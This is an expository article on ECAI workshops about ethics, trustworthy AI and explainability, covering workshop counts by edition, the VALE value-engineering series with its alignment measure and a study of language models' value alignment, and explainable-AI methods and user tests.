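# Workshops on trustworthy AI, ethics and explainability at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI)

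## How ECAI workshops work and how those on ethics and trust grew

The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) is Europe's general research conference on AI, with topics from logic and planning to machine learning and robotics. It opens with a programme of workshops, which run alongside the main conference. A small group of researchers proposes and runs each workshop, which covers one topic and lasts from half a day to two days. In 2014, none of the 21 workshops had ethics, fairness, explanation or trust in its title. In 2025, eleven workshops were on these topics. Their organisers share an interest in whether people have good reason to trust AI, and they work on software that reasons about human values, methods that let people understand why a system gave a certain output, tests for discrimination, and ways to keep a system under human control.

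### A conference that became yearly

The name ECAI dates from a 1982 meeting in Orsay, near Paris, according to *History of ECAI* by EurAI, the association of Europe's national AI societies. The editions are numbered from 1974 because the count includes four conferences that the society AISB ran before EurAI existed. From 1982 to 2022, EurAI and one of its member societies organised an ECAI in every even-numbered year, and since 2023 the conference has met annually. *The world's elite in Artificial Intelligence will meet in Santiago de Compostela*, an announcement of the 2024 edition by CiTIUS, a research centre in the host city, attributes the change to interest in the field and its constant progress.

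In 2018, 2022 and 2026 ECAI met jointly with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's worldwide general conference. These joint editions draw on a wider pool of organisers, and different people choose the workshops. The conference brochure, *IJCAI-ECAI-2022 Technical Program* (2022), lists both workshop chairs as working at the University of California, Los Angeles. The 2020 chairs came from A Coruña and Vienna.

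ECAI workshops take place before the main conference. The plan for Bologna in 2025 was two days of tutorials, workshops and a doctoral consortium (a meeting for PhD students), followed by four days of the main conference (AIhub, *Looking ahead to #ECAI2025*, 2025).

### From proposal to proceedings

Anyone in the field may propose a workshop. Dignum (2016), in *2nd Call for workshops at ECAI 2016*, asked proposers for a title, a profile of each organiser, a short description, the research groups likely to attend and the number of papers they expected. Turrini (2023), in *ECAI'23 Call for Workshops (deadline Feb 27th)*, asked for nearly the same information. In 2023 the chairs scheduled their decisions for two weeks after the deadline. Most workshops consist of talks on peer-reviewed papers followed by discussion, though the chairs have also welcomed competitions and untried formats.

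The fullest account of how workshops are chosen comes from the joint conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026. A workshop programme committee was to make the choice, weighing the topic's interest to the expected audience, the quality of the proposal, the balance and distinctness of topics across the programme, past attendance and the organisers' experience. It could also ask groups with overlapping ideas to merge. Favouring distinct topics and merging similar proposals holds down the number of workshops on a popular subject, so a count of workshops can understate interest in it.

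Participants pay a workshop fee. In 2016, 2020 and 2023, the ECAI chairs aimed for at least ten registrations per workshop and warned that they might cancel any that fell short. Once a proposal is accepted, its organisers do most of the remaining work. At ECAI 2025, they were responsible for building a website, sending out a call for papers, handling submissions, publishing a programme, running the workshop and arranging proceedings if they wanted any.

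ECAI usually doesn't publish workshop proceedings itself. In the call for workshops, Turrini suggested that organisers use their own websites or CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop papers. Pedroza, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CEUR-WS to publish *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*, the proceedings of a workshop on AI safety, less than two months after the meeting. Turrini had ruled out official proceedings for the 2023 workshops, but ECAI later announced two volumes of their papers from the publisher Springer, free to read for a month. The organisers of AI for Justice, a workshop at ECAI 2016, arranged for its papers to be distributed electronically with the conference proceedings and for a law journal to consider extended versions of some. Because workshop papers are spread across publishers and websites, the official workshop lists are the best record of a whole edition.

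### The seven requirements of 2019

Many calls for papers cite a European policy document, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines are not law. Under them, AI is trustworthy when it is lawful, ethical and robust, and seven requirements spell out what that takes:

1. human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about a system and step in when they need to;
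2. technical robustness and safety: the system withstands errors and attacks, and has a fallback when something goes wrong;
3. privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality;
4. transparency: people can trace and explain decisions, and they know when they are dealing with an AI system;
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all;
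6. societal and environmental well-being: the effects on society, democracy and the environment count too;
7. accountability: somebody answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

Explainable AI belongs mainly under transparency, work on bias under the fifth heading, and human-centred AI mostly under agency and oversight. Some research, such as work on building values into software, falls under several requirements.

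### How many workshops, by edition

The conference publishes no count of workshops by subject, so the figures below come from a new count based on the titles in the official lists. A workshop counts if its title names ethics, responsibility, values, fairness or bias, explanation or transparency, trustworthiness, or human-centred AI. "Interpretable" counts as explanation, and "human-centric" as human-centred. This test is crude and excludes VeriLearn, a 2023 workshop on verifying systems that learn, although its organisers listed fairness among the properties to verify. But anyone can repeat the count, and using full descriptions would include almost every workshop, because organisers across AI now promise some explainability.

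The titles come from ECAI 2014, ECAI 2020, ECAI 2023, ECAI 2024's *Workshops* and ECAI 2025. For the joint editions, they come from IJCAI-ECAI 2018's *Workshops*, IJCAI-ECAI 2022's *Accepted Workshops* and IJCAI-ECAI 2026.

| Edition | All workshops | On this subject | Share | Workshops counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Prague | 21 | 0 | 0% | none |
| 2018, Stockholm (joint) | 65 | 1 | 2% | one entry grouping four workshops on fairness, interpretability and explanation |
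| 2020, online | 31 | 4 | 13% | AI for a Fair, Just and Equitable World; New Foundations for Human-Centered AI (NeHuAI); Foundations of Trustworthy AI (TAILOR); Formal and Cognitive Foundations for Human-Centred Computing |
| 2022, Vienna (joint) | 33 | 2 | 6% | Trustworthy Federated Learning; Explainable AI (XAI) |
| 2023, Kraków | 21 | 7 | 33% | AEQUITAS (fairness and bias); EGAI (ethics of AI in games); RAAIT (responsible applied AI); TACTFUL (trustworthy AI for traffic control); VALE (value engineering); XI-ML and XAI^3 (explanation) |
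| 2024, Santiago de Compostela | 36 | 9 | 25% | SC4AI and AIEB (ethics); VECOMP (value engineering and compliance); AEQUITAS; TSDO (trustworthy decision-making); ArgNLE, DAO-XAI, EXPLIMED and MAI-XAI (explanation) |
| 2025, Bologna | 57 | 11 | 19% | AEQUITAS; TRUST-AI (trustworthy AI); VALE; CLEAR (transparency); ArgXAI, EASi, EXCD, EXPLIMED, MAI-XAI, UCEX-XAI and XAI-KRKG (explanation) |
| 2026, Bremen (joint) | 39 | 8 | 21% | SAFER and TRUST-AI (trustworthy AI); RobustifAI (human-centric systems); VALE; ETHICAIA (ethics of clinical AI); CLEAR; XAI and EASi-EXPLIMED (explanation) |

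The table has no row for 2016, because no complete list of that edition's workshops is available. Its theme was "AI for human values".

Several entries require judgement. The 2018 programme is the hardest to compare because IJCAI-ECAI shared it with two other conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS). The organisers warned in IJCAI-ECAI 2018's *Joint IJCAI/ECAI/AAMAS/ICML Workshops* that space was short and that they would probably merge related proposals. One result was a three-day "federation" of four workshops listed under a single number. If the four are counted separately, the figure is 4 of 68, or 6%. Two other 2018 titles, "Humanizing AI" and "TRUST Workshop", are borderline under the rule and are excluded.

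The 2020 count of four workshops is also uncertain. One of them used "fair" in the broad sense of a just world, in connection with the United Nations' development goals, and another concerned human-centred computing rather than AI, so a strict count would be two. A lenient count might be five, because another workshop is listed only by its acronym, DEXA HAI, and its full name may refer to explanation. For 2022, the brochure gives 32 workshops and the online list 33. The brochure omits a workshop on statistical relational AI, which is unrelated to ethics or trust. The 2024 count excludes "Human-Aware AI in Industry 5.0" because being aware of humans is a weaker claim than being centred on them.

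In 2025 the official list has 56 entries and omits VALE, the workshop on building human values into AI. The table includes VALE because the workshop's own announcement lists it as part of the conference, on 25 October at the University of Bologna. The 2026 list has 40 entries, one marked as cancelled. The count excludes a workshop on "fair division", a branch of economics and mathematics concerned with splitting goods among people who value them differently, because it has little to do with discrimination by AI systems. EASi, on explainable AI in space, and EXPLIMED, on explainable AI in medicine, had separate slots in 2025 but shared one in 2026. Had they stayed separate, the 2026 count would be 9 of 40.

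The count leaves out workshops that are only about safety, although safety overlaps with ethics and trust. The first session of AISafety, the 2022 safety workshop, dealt with ethics, fairness, bias and accountability. Including safety workshops would double the 2022 figure to 4 of 33, adding AISafety and a workshop on safe reinforcement learning (training by reward). It would raise the 2026 figure to 10 of 39, adding Safe Physical AI and a workshop on the safety of AI-generated content. It would also add one workshop in 2018, on deep learning in safety-critical engineering, and none in other years. The only important change is that the share would rise from 19% in 2025 to 26% in 2026 instead of staying almost flat.

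### More workshops, a smaller share

From 2023 to 2025 the number of workshops on the subject rose from seven to eleven, but their share of the programme fell from a third to about a fifth because the whole programme grew faster, from 21 workshops to 57. The share fell partly because the 2023 programme was so small. It was no bigger than the one in Prague nine years before, and each workshop made up nearly five percent of it.

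The fall in share was also uneven. It came entirely from workshops on ethics, responsibility, values, fairness and trustworthiness, of which there were five in 2023, five in 2024 and three in 2025. Workshops on explanation or transparency went from two to four to eight over the same years, growing faster than the programme as a whole. These counts are only a rough guide to research interests, because the wording of titles is partly a matter of fashion. In 2024 Hendrik Baier, Yingqian Zhang and four colleagues ran a workshop on "trustworthy" sequential decision-making, and in 2025 Baier and Zhang ran one with two new partners on "evaluating explainable AI and complex decision-making". The two workshops are counted under different topics, though the research interests behind them may have been much the same.

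The table counts a half-day workshop the same as a two-day one. Measured in workshop days, the subject's share of the programme was about 29% in 2023, 24% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 25% in 2026. This share also declined to 2025, but its recovery in 2026 is clearer than in the simple count, largely because TRUST-AI went from half a day to two days.

Joint editions, which have a worldwide audience, are best compared with one another. Workshops on ethics and trust made up 6% of their workshops in 2018 (counting the four grouped workshops separately), 6% in 2022 and 21% in 2026. On that comparison, the share more than tripled in four years, and the decline after 2023 looks more like a return from an unusual peak than a loss of interest.

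### What drove the growth

Policy partly explains the growth of the programme as a whole. The ECAI 2020 organisers wrote in their *Call for Workshop Proposals* that they wanted more workshops and more diverse ones. But the jump to 57 came five years later, and no organiser has published a reason for it.

One possible reason for the growth in workshops on ethics and trust is the 2016 conference theme. Its effect on that year's programme is well documented. *ECAI2016* (ECAI 2016, 2016) announced a special track on AI and human values, and *News from ECAI2016* (Verberne, 2016) advertised a public session on the topic at the Peace Palace in The Hague. The organisers of AI for Justice explicitly tied their theme to the conference's. Those of EDIA, a new workshop on ethics in the design of intelligent agents, invited authors whose papers the special track had rejected to resubmit them. Bonnet,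 Harbers and colleagues (2016) published EDIA's proceedings as *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents*, so at least one 2016 workshop meets the counting rule. A lasting effect is harder to see. The next two standalone editions of ECAI had four and then seven such workshops, but a joint edition between them had only two.

The 2019 guidelines fit the timing a little better, since workshops with "trustworthy" and "human-centered" in their titles appeared in 2020. The organisers of TRUST-AI justified their 2025 meeting partly by saying that "guidelines and legislation" now set out requirements in growing detail, which is direct evidence of influence on one workshop. The 2022 conference in Vienna is evidence against a larger role. It gave a whole panel to the "European approach to AI", which emphasises human-centric and trustworthy technology, but only one workshop that year, Trustworthy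 Federated Learning, had either word in its title. The guidelines gave this research a common vocabulary and probably some new organisers, but they did not start it, since much of it is older. One of the four workshops grouped together in 2018, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, was already in its fifth edition.

The evidence that the EU AI Act, the Union's law on AI, contributed to the growth is even weaker. The Act came into force in August 2024, after the seven workshops of 2023 had taken place and most of the 2024 workshops had closed their calls for papers. Researchers may well have prepared for it, as the proposal had been public since 2021, and the phrase "compliance mechanisms" in VECOMP's title suggests this. Apart from that title and the remark in the TRUST-AI call, little in the lists and calls connects the Act with the number of workshops.

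The evidence for the role of EU research funding is more concrete. EU-funded projects need to show their results and build a community, and a workshop at ECAI does both. TAILOR, which ran the 2020 workshop on the foundations of trustworthy AI, is listed in the 2022 brochure as an "EU Network of Excellence", a type of project that the EU funds to link research groups. In 2023 one programme entry, "Awareness Inside", was an open meeting of eight projects under a single EU funding scheme, though it is not counted here because its topic was machine awareness. National funding works the same way. University of Bamberg's *Two Workshops at ECAI 2023* linked a workshop on AI in education to a project funded by the German government. These cases show that funded projects lead to workshops, but only TAILOR's was about ethics or trust, and it came before the growth of 2023 to 2025. Funding therefore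 remains a plausible cause of that growth, supported by one good example.

Recurring workshops explain a good part of the numbers, even without outside pressure. Of the eleven workshops in 2025, at least five continued an earlier series: AEQUITAS, ArgXAI, EXPLIMED, MAI-XAI and VALE. A group that has already found speakers, reviewers and an audience can propose the same event again with little extra work, and since 2023 it has been able to do so every year instead of every two years. Selection also helps recurring workshops, since the 2026 committee counted past attendance and experienced organisers in a proposal's favour.

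## The VALE workshops on building human values into AI

The workshop on Value Engineering in AI (VALE), first held in 2023, has become the main place at ECAI for work on human values. Its organisers want software that holds an explicit description of values such as fairness or security, reasons with that description and can use it to justify its behaviour. Researchers had discussed how a machine might reason about right and wrong at an earlier ECAI workshop, Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents (EDIA), held in The Hague on 30 August 2016.

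### EDIA, the forerunner

In this field, an intelligent agent is a program or robot that makes decisions and acts on its own. The organisers' examples included search engines, self-driving cars, care robots and military technology, according to ISPR's *Call* (2016), a copy of the call for papers on a research society's website. Bonnet and colleagues ran the workshop, and came from the University of Caen Normandy, Delft University, the University of Washington and Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. They accepted nine papers and split them into two sessions, one with four on ethical issues and applications and the other with five on ethical models. Bertram Malle and Jeremy Pitt gave invited talks.

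Bonnemains and colleagues tried to formalise how different ethical frameworks answer a dilemma. They described a situation by the decisions open to an agent and the effects of each decision, then wrote several frameworks, including consequentialism and duty-based ethics, as rules for judging those decisions. Their test case was the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Such a model can show exactly where two frameworks disagree, but a machine would still need a way to choose between them.

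The researchers around VALE mostly formalise individual values, and the rules meant to serve them, rather than whole moral theories.

### Values, norms and outcomes

Steels (2024) set out the basic notions in *Values, Norms and AI*, the opening chapter of the first VALE volume. He started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what somebody will do by assuming that they have beliefs, goals and intentions. Steels's "moral stance" also assumes that they follow norms which reflect values. People take this stance towards each other all the time. Steels argued that AI systems need it too wherever their decisions affect people's choices, well-being or rights, most obviously in medicine, where treatment protocols involve judgements about patients' rights, costs and sometimes religion.

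His scheme links values, norms and outcomes in a triangle. Values are general, abstract principles by which people judge actions and rules. Norms limit what an agent may do, and social pressure, sanctions or rewards back them up. Outcomes are the effects of what a system does, or of what people do while using it. Values shape norms, norms influence outcomes, and people can also judge outcomes directly by the values. A norm or an outcome that adequately reflects the values is "value-aligned", and an outcome that follows the norms is "norm-aligned".

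Things can go wrong on any side of the triangle. Steels's example is YouTube, whose guidelines reflect a widely shared value by forbidding the recommendation of pornography to children. He wrote that the platform had not managed to enforce them despite significant effort, and that its owners might rank profit above protecting children. Better guidelines won't fix poor enforcement, and better enforcement software may not help much if the owners put profit first.

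Steels also distinguished value alignment from value awareness. A system is value-aware if it contains a formal representation of values that determine its behaviour, or the behaviour it expects of its users. A driver who knows that red means stop but drives through when no cars are coming is aware of the norm but not aligned with it. Conversely, a chatbot trained on huge amounts of human writing may give answers that fit its users' values without containing any representation of those values that an engineer could identify.

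Awareness therefore does not guarantee good behaviour, but Steels expected it to make explanation possible. A social media platform that holds its rules and values explicitly could tell a blocked user which rule they broke and why the rule exists. Whether the rule serves the value has to be measured separately.

### How to measure alignment

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed such a measurement. All five worked at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) near Barcelona, and Nardine Osman later co-chaired VALE. They treat the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and a value as a preference over those states. For a given agent and value, the function Prf takes two states and returns a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the second state is better by that value and negative if it is worse. For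 instance, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state with equal pay to one without it.

A norm changes where actions lead. With a 20% income tax, receiving a salary takes a worker to a state with 80% of that salary in hand. To score the norm, one follows the paths that events could take once it applies and averages the preference over every step:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}(S,A,T)=\frac{\sum_{p\in paths}\ \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\,p_F[d])}{\sum_{p\in paths} length(p)}$$

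Here *α* is the agent, *n* the norm and *v* the value. *S*, *A* and *T* are the states, actions and transitions of the world before the norm applies. The paths *p* are those of the world with the norm in force, and *p_I*[*d*] and *p_F*[*d*] are the states before and after step *d*. A positive score means the norm is aligned with the value. Subtracting one norm's score from another's gives their relative alignment. Because the number of paths is usually enormous, Sierra and colleagues estimate the score from a random sample of fixed-length paths.

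As an invented example, suppose that equality in a small society has a score between 0 and 1, that the preference between two states is the change in this score, and that there is one path of two steps. Under a tax rule, equality goes from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.55. The changes are +0.10 and +0.05, so the rule's alignment is their average, +0.075. Without the rule, equality goes from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.37, and the average change is −0.015. The relative alignment of the tax rule is the difference between the two averages, 0.09.

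The example also shows that when preferences are plain differences, the intermediate states on the path cancel out. A tax rule under which equality fell to 0.10 before recovering to 0.55 would score the same +0.075, although people would have lived through a very unequal period. Sierra and colleagues noted that some people may prefer a steady rise to a fluctuating one and suggested that the variance could be informative. They left this to later work, along with the question of whether distant states should weigh more than near ones.

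Their own test used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other player earns nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. For each setting, they sampled 20,000 simulated games of ten rounds each.

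For an agent who wanted the two players' total gains to be as equal as possible, the incremental tax worked best whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because the agent's measure is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total, and taking a third from both doesn't change that ratio. When both players chose at random, no norm had an advantage. An agent who cared only about personal gain and always cooperated did best by its own standard with no tax.

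These results depend heavily on the simplification that players chose their moves at random and never reacted to the taxes, although the theory treats norms as incentives that change behaviour. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. Real players would therefore have less reason to cooperate, and society would get poorer, but the equality score does not measure total wealth.

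Montes and Sierra (2020), from the same group, added equilibrium and optimality concepts to the measure, modelled on those of game theory. In keynote slides from CoopIS (2025), a conference on cooperative information systems, Sierra called norms the main mechanism for promoting values and described a procedure for designing them. An engineer chooses the values of interest and writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate. An optimisation program then searches for the parameter settings that give the highest alignment. Finally, the engineer checks how much each norm contributes and whether the values are compatible, and revises the norms.

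### Whose values, and how to combine them

The *α* in the formula stands for one agent, so a norm's alignment score always depends on somebody's point of view. Even people who agree on the word "equality" may disagree on the function behind it. Sierra and colleagues tried four functions in their game, one of which ignored equality. At the first VALE workshop, Montes, Osman and Sierra addressed this dependence on point of view with a framework that, in Steels's summary, takes the perspective of others into account.

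A public system has to serve many people with many values, so its designers must combine the scores. If they use a plain average throughout, the order in which they combine values and people makes no difference. Sierra and colleagues pointed out that with other methods the order can matter. It can even reverse the result, as a second invented example shows. Ana scores a proposed rule +0.6 for security and −0.2 for privacy, and Ben scores it the other way round. Suppose the designers combine values by taking the lowest score, so that a high score on one value cannot make up for a low score on another, and combine people by averaging. If they combine the values first, Ana and Ben each end up at −0.2, and the rule fails. If they combine the people first, security and privacy each average +0.2, and the rule passes.

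Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to reach a joint decision, has a long list of such puzzles. The oldest is that one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so that no option beats all the others. At ECAI 2024, Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised a two-day workshop on applying this theory to AI, Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI). Researchers who take this approach start from the disagreement and ask which procedure for settling it is defensible. Nobody can use the alignment measure on behalf of a group without first answering that question, and Sierra and colleagues explicitly left the choice of procedure open.

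### Four editions of VALE

The first VALE workshop took place in Kraków on 30 September 2023, according to VALE 2023's *Value Engineering in AI* (2023). Steels's chapter has 30 October, which must be a misprint because the conference ended on 5 October. Katarzyna Budzynska of Warsaw University of Technology chaired it with Osman and Steels. The proceedings, which Osman and Steels (2024), in *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, edited for Springer, contain 16 full papers, four on each of four themes:

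- frameworks for representing norms and values;
- detection of the values in a text or in an AI system's behaviour;
- learning and engineering of value-aligned policies;
- implementation of norms in applications, namely military decisions, taxi scheduling, hiring and school places.

The methods varied as much as the applications. Some authors used answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the outcomes that satisfy them all. Others used neural networks, knowledge graphs or reinforcement learning under constraints.

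In Santiago de Compostela in 2024, VALE became one of two tracks in a joint workshop called VECOMP. The organisers based the split on the 2019 guidelines' call for lawful and ethical AI, and gave VALE the ethical part in VALE 2024's *Value Engineering in AI* (2024). Ken Satoh, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Gauvain Bourgne and Adrian Paschke ran the other track, on compliance with legal and ethical norms. Juris-Informatics Center's *AI Compliance Mechanisms for Legal/Ethical Norms* (2024) lists six 15-minute talks for that track. One team connected a planning program to separate legal and ethical checkers. Another presented a chat application that moderates hate speech in line with EU law on data protection and digital services, and a third worked on compliance with the EU AI Act.

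The VALE track that year had only posters, four or five to a session. *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Osman and Steels, 2025) again contains 16 full papers, now grouped under value identification, value-driven decision making, and ethical issues including explainability.

VALE was a separate workshop again in 2025, held in Bologna on 25 October and chaired by Osman and Steels. The draft schedule in VALE 2025's *Program* (2025) had three sessions of five or six papers, with eight-minute talks without questions followed by discussion at posters. The third volume, *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has 15 papers from 19 submissions, in sections on foundations and frameworks, value learning and aggregation, and value alignment. The three volumes have 16, 16 and 15 papers, so the series has kept its size while the ECAI workshop programme grew and shrank. The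 79% acceptance rate suggests a small community whose members mostly want to hear about each other's work.

The fourth edition, VALE 2026, was part of the workshop days in Bremen from 15 to 17 August 2026. In *Value Engineering in AI* (2026), the organisers widened the range of subjects to include generative AI, robots and other physical systems, participatory design, and how people perceive value-aligned systems. They also asked one author of every submission to review at least one other paper. The workshop's website features Mark Neerincx of Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, and describes his work on dividing moral decisions between people and machines so that people keep meaningful control, in settings such as firefighting.

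The topic lists also came to mention norms less over the four years. In 2023 and 2024, the first four topics all paired values with norms, as in "value and norm representation". In 2025 only one topic, on enforcement, used the word "norm", and in 2026 none did. The 2025 volume has a section on learning and aggregating values but none on norms. The organisers clearly began to invite more work on where a system gets its values from, but this isn't good evidence of a change of theory, since Sierra's 2025 slides still put norms at the centre.

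### Testing language models for values

That question is especially pressing for large language models, because nobody writes down the models' values. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, a paper for the first VALE workshop, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues tested five models. They used 20 ordinary situations in a home rather than trolley problems, which they thought were a poor guide to everyday morality. In one situation, a guest asks about the family's finances. In another, a child wants a snack that the mother has forbidden.

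The team gave each model a one-line setting and a situation, asked what it would do, and collected three answers per situation. Three people answered the same questions. In June 2023 the team recruited 300 online raters, of whom 222 passed a control question. The raters scored how much sense each answer made and how much they agreed with it, and the team used the agreement score to measure value alignment. The raters also compared a model's full set of answers with a human's.

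| Who answered | Makes sense (of 10) | Rater agrees (of 10) | Raters who preferred the model to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 8.19 | 30 of 37 |
| PaLM-2 | 8.87 | 8.23 | 28 of 40 |
| Humans | 8.72 | 7.67 | – |
| GPT-3 | 8.55 | 7.93 | 22 of 30 |
| LLaMA-2 | 6.54 | 5.25 | 7 of 41 |
| BLOOM | 6.27 | 4.65 | 4 of 34 |

Three of the five models did about as well as the humans. LLaMA-2 and BLOOM did much worse, and one of LLaMA-2's replies to the guest who asked about money was to slap him on the nose. Raters were poor at telling which answers came from a computer. A statistical test could rule out guessing only for GPT-4, whose answers 24 of 37 raters identified as a computer's.

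The human baseline consists of only 60 sentences by three people who did not know what the study was about, so one person's habits affect it a lot. One of the three, a 67-year-old man, sided with the child about the snack. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of alignment, because a rater may like an answer for its polite tone. Most raters lived in five countries, including Britain, Ireland and South Africa, but the values that matter in a home vary by culture. Abbo and colleagues gave the example of breaking spaghetti before cooking it, which is convenient in the United States and frowned upon in Italy.

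It is much less clear what the scores show about awareness. Steels's chapter lists the paper as "Do LLMs show traits of value awareness?", but it was published with "alignment" in the title instead. Abbo and colleagues concluded that the models can be value-aligned and called this a requirement for being value-aware. Steels's driver at the red light is a counterexample, since he is aware without being aligned. They disagree partly because they define awareness differently. For Steels, it means an explicit formal representation, which an ordinary language model lacks however well it behaves. Abbo and colleagues meant conscious knowledge of values, so they discussed whether language models are conscious, which a test using 20 household scenes cannot settle.

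A home robot would also have to notice what matters in a scene before anyone could describe it in a prompt. In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, from the second VALE volume, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) showed pictures of home scenes to models that process both images and text. They compared the elements the models picked out as relevant with those that human annotators chose.

### The case for explicit values, and Steels's warnings

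In every call for papers, VALE's organisers have argued that because values guide human morality, they can also guide the morality of software, provided the software can reason about them. Such a system would make value-aligned decisions, interpret what people do in terms of values, and make its users more aware of their own. Steels added a political argument for writing values down, which is that they can then at least be debated publicly. At present the values behind an AI system are hidden and can change at the whim of its owner or simply because the training data changed, whereas laws go through scrutiny and public approval.

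Abbo and colleagues raised the main practical objection to representing values explicitly. Somebody would have to define the values, work out how they influence each other and connect them to real objects and events, which they considered unmanageable. People could inspect such a representation, but they might never finish building it. Language models avoid this work because they learn values from text, and they often behave well, but their behaviour is hard to account for. When a language model explains an answer, it generates further plausible text rather than an account of the calculation that led to the answer.

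Steels, although he co-chaired the workshop, warned instead that explicit values might work too well as an instrument of control, and he named an increase in technocratic control as perhaps the biggest danger. Values make sense for a community at a certain time and can linger after conditions have changed. Parliaments deliberately leave laws somewhat vague so that courts can adapt them and deal with unusual cases. Software has much less room for vagueness. The alignment measure, for example, cannot produce a number until somebody picks an exact function for equality, and whoever picks it settles a political question that a law might have left to the courts.

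Steels wrote that "we should refrain from too hastily introducing value-aware AI in real world settings" until researchers know how to keep this flexibility and respect privacy and self-determination. One project in the same circle is already close to such a setting. According to *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), researchers are working with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to define four principles of medical ethics formally: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. They are developing software that tells doctors how well a medical decision fits these principles. The doctors still decide, so a mistaken definition would do less damage than in a system that acted on its own, as long as they feel free to disagree with the software.

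## The workshops on explainable AI

Most AI systems learn from data and hold no explicit values that could be cited to justify a decision, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for other ways to explain what these systems do. Cimiano, Giannotti and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the Second Multimodal, Affective and Interactive eXplainable AI Workshop*, define the field as developing methods that make a learned model's decisions and predictions understandable to people, from machine learning experts to lay users. They also want explanations to help people take appropriate action. By that standard, someone whose loan application is rejected should learn why the model rejected it and what to do next.

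### Three meanings of explanation

Researchers at these workshops use "explanation" and related words for three different things:

- a readable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output;
- an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method computes for a model too complicated to follow;
- transparency, meaning information about how people built a system, what data they used and how they use it now.

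XI-ML, a workshop on explainable and interpretable machine learning, shows how easily these concepts are grouped together. Its organisers listed transparency, interpretability, accountability and explainability together in the ECAI 2023 programme, and invited work on both readable models and explaining a model's output.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on ten yes-or-no questions, lends to anyone with at least seven points, and refuses Maria. She can add up her own score and see that she has six. The scorecard is a readable model, so its decision needs no further explanation.

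A bank might instead use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, so the bank might compute Shapley values, which divide the difference between the model's average output and its output for Maria among the facts about her. In an invented example, the average chance of approval is 70%. Knowing only the state of Maria's current account lowers it to 50%, knowing only her savings lowers it to 60%, and knowing both lowers it to 30%. The account therefore lowers her chance by 20 points if it is considered before her savings and by 30 points if it is considered after, an average of 25. The same calculation for savings gives 15, and the two values add up to the full drop of 40 points. Another common method is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller loan.

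Both methods describe only how the model behaves. Maria needs transparency from the bank to learn whether it trained the model on data from customers like her, whether an employee reviewed the refusal and where she can appeal. A bank could disclose all of this and still not know why the model turned her down.

### Media, dialogue and emotion

The workshop on multimodal, affective and interactive XAI (MAI-XAI) addresses the problem that an accurate explanation can still fail if it reaches people in the wrong form. Its organisers want explanations that combine text, speech, pictures and tables, take account of people's emotions, and adapt in conversation to what a person has understood. *Preface of the Proceedings of the Workshop on Multimodal, Affective and Interactive* (Alonso-Moral, Anthis et al., 2024) introduces the first edition, which had 15 organisers. Philipp Cimiano of Bielefeld University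 and six colleagues ran the second in 2025. Each edition received 18 submissions and accepted nine. In 2024, according to the MAI-XAI 24 Workshop's *Call for papers*, authors whose papers the main conference had rejected could ask for a place. Mike Sips and three colleagues ran a half-day workshop in 2025, User-Centered Explanations in XAI (UCEX-XAI), which started from the needs of users.

One of the larger user tests at MAI-XAI was about Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as points joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities at each point. Evidence can change probabilities both along the arrows and against them. In a small textbook network about lung cancer, for example, a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer from about 1.2% to 5.0%. For *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people online,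 taught them the basics and gave them a five-question quiz. Each participant then saw one car accident case from an insurance network. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were around $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%.

Participants first rated the prediction alone, then rated an explanation of it. The method traces the chains of reasoning from the evidence to the answer, ranks them by how much they change the probability, and describes each step in words. For example, one chain ran from the brakes and the medical costs to the likely severity of the accident, and then to the damage. Most participants found the explanation clear and agreed that it helped them understand the prediction and trust it more.

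Babakov and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their results section charts the ratings without giving a significance test. Everyone saw the explanation second, there was no comparison group without it, and participants rated different statements before and after it. The team also dropped 36 participants from the analysis, 25 of them for scoring below four out of five on the quiz, so the remaining 88 had already grasped the basics. The written comments are probably more useful than the ratings. Several participants complained that the diagram showed only the final probabilities while the text described a step-by-step change.

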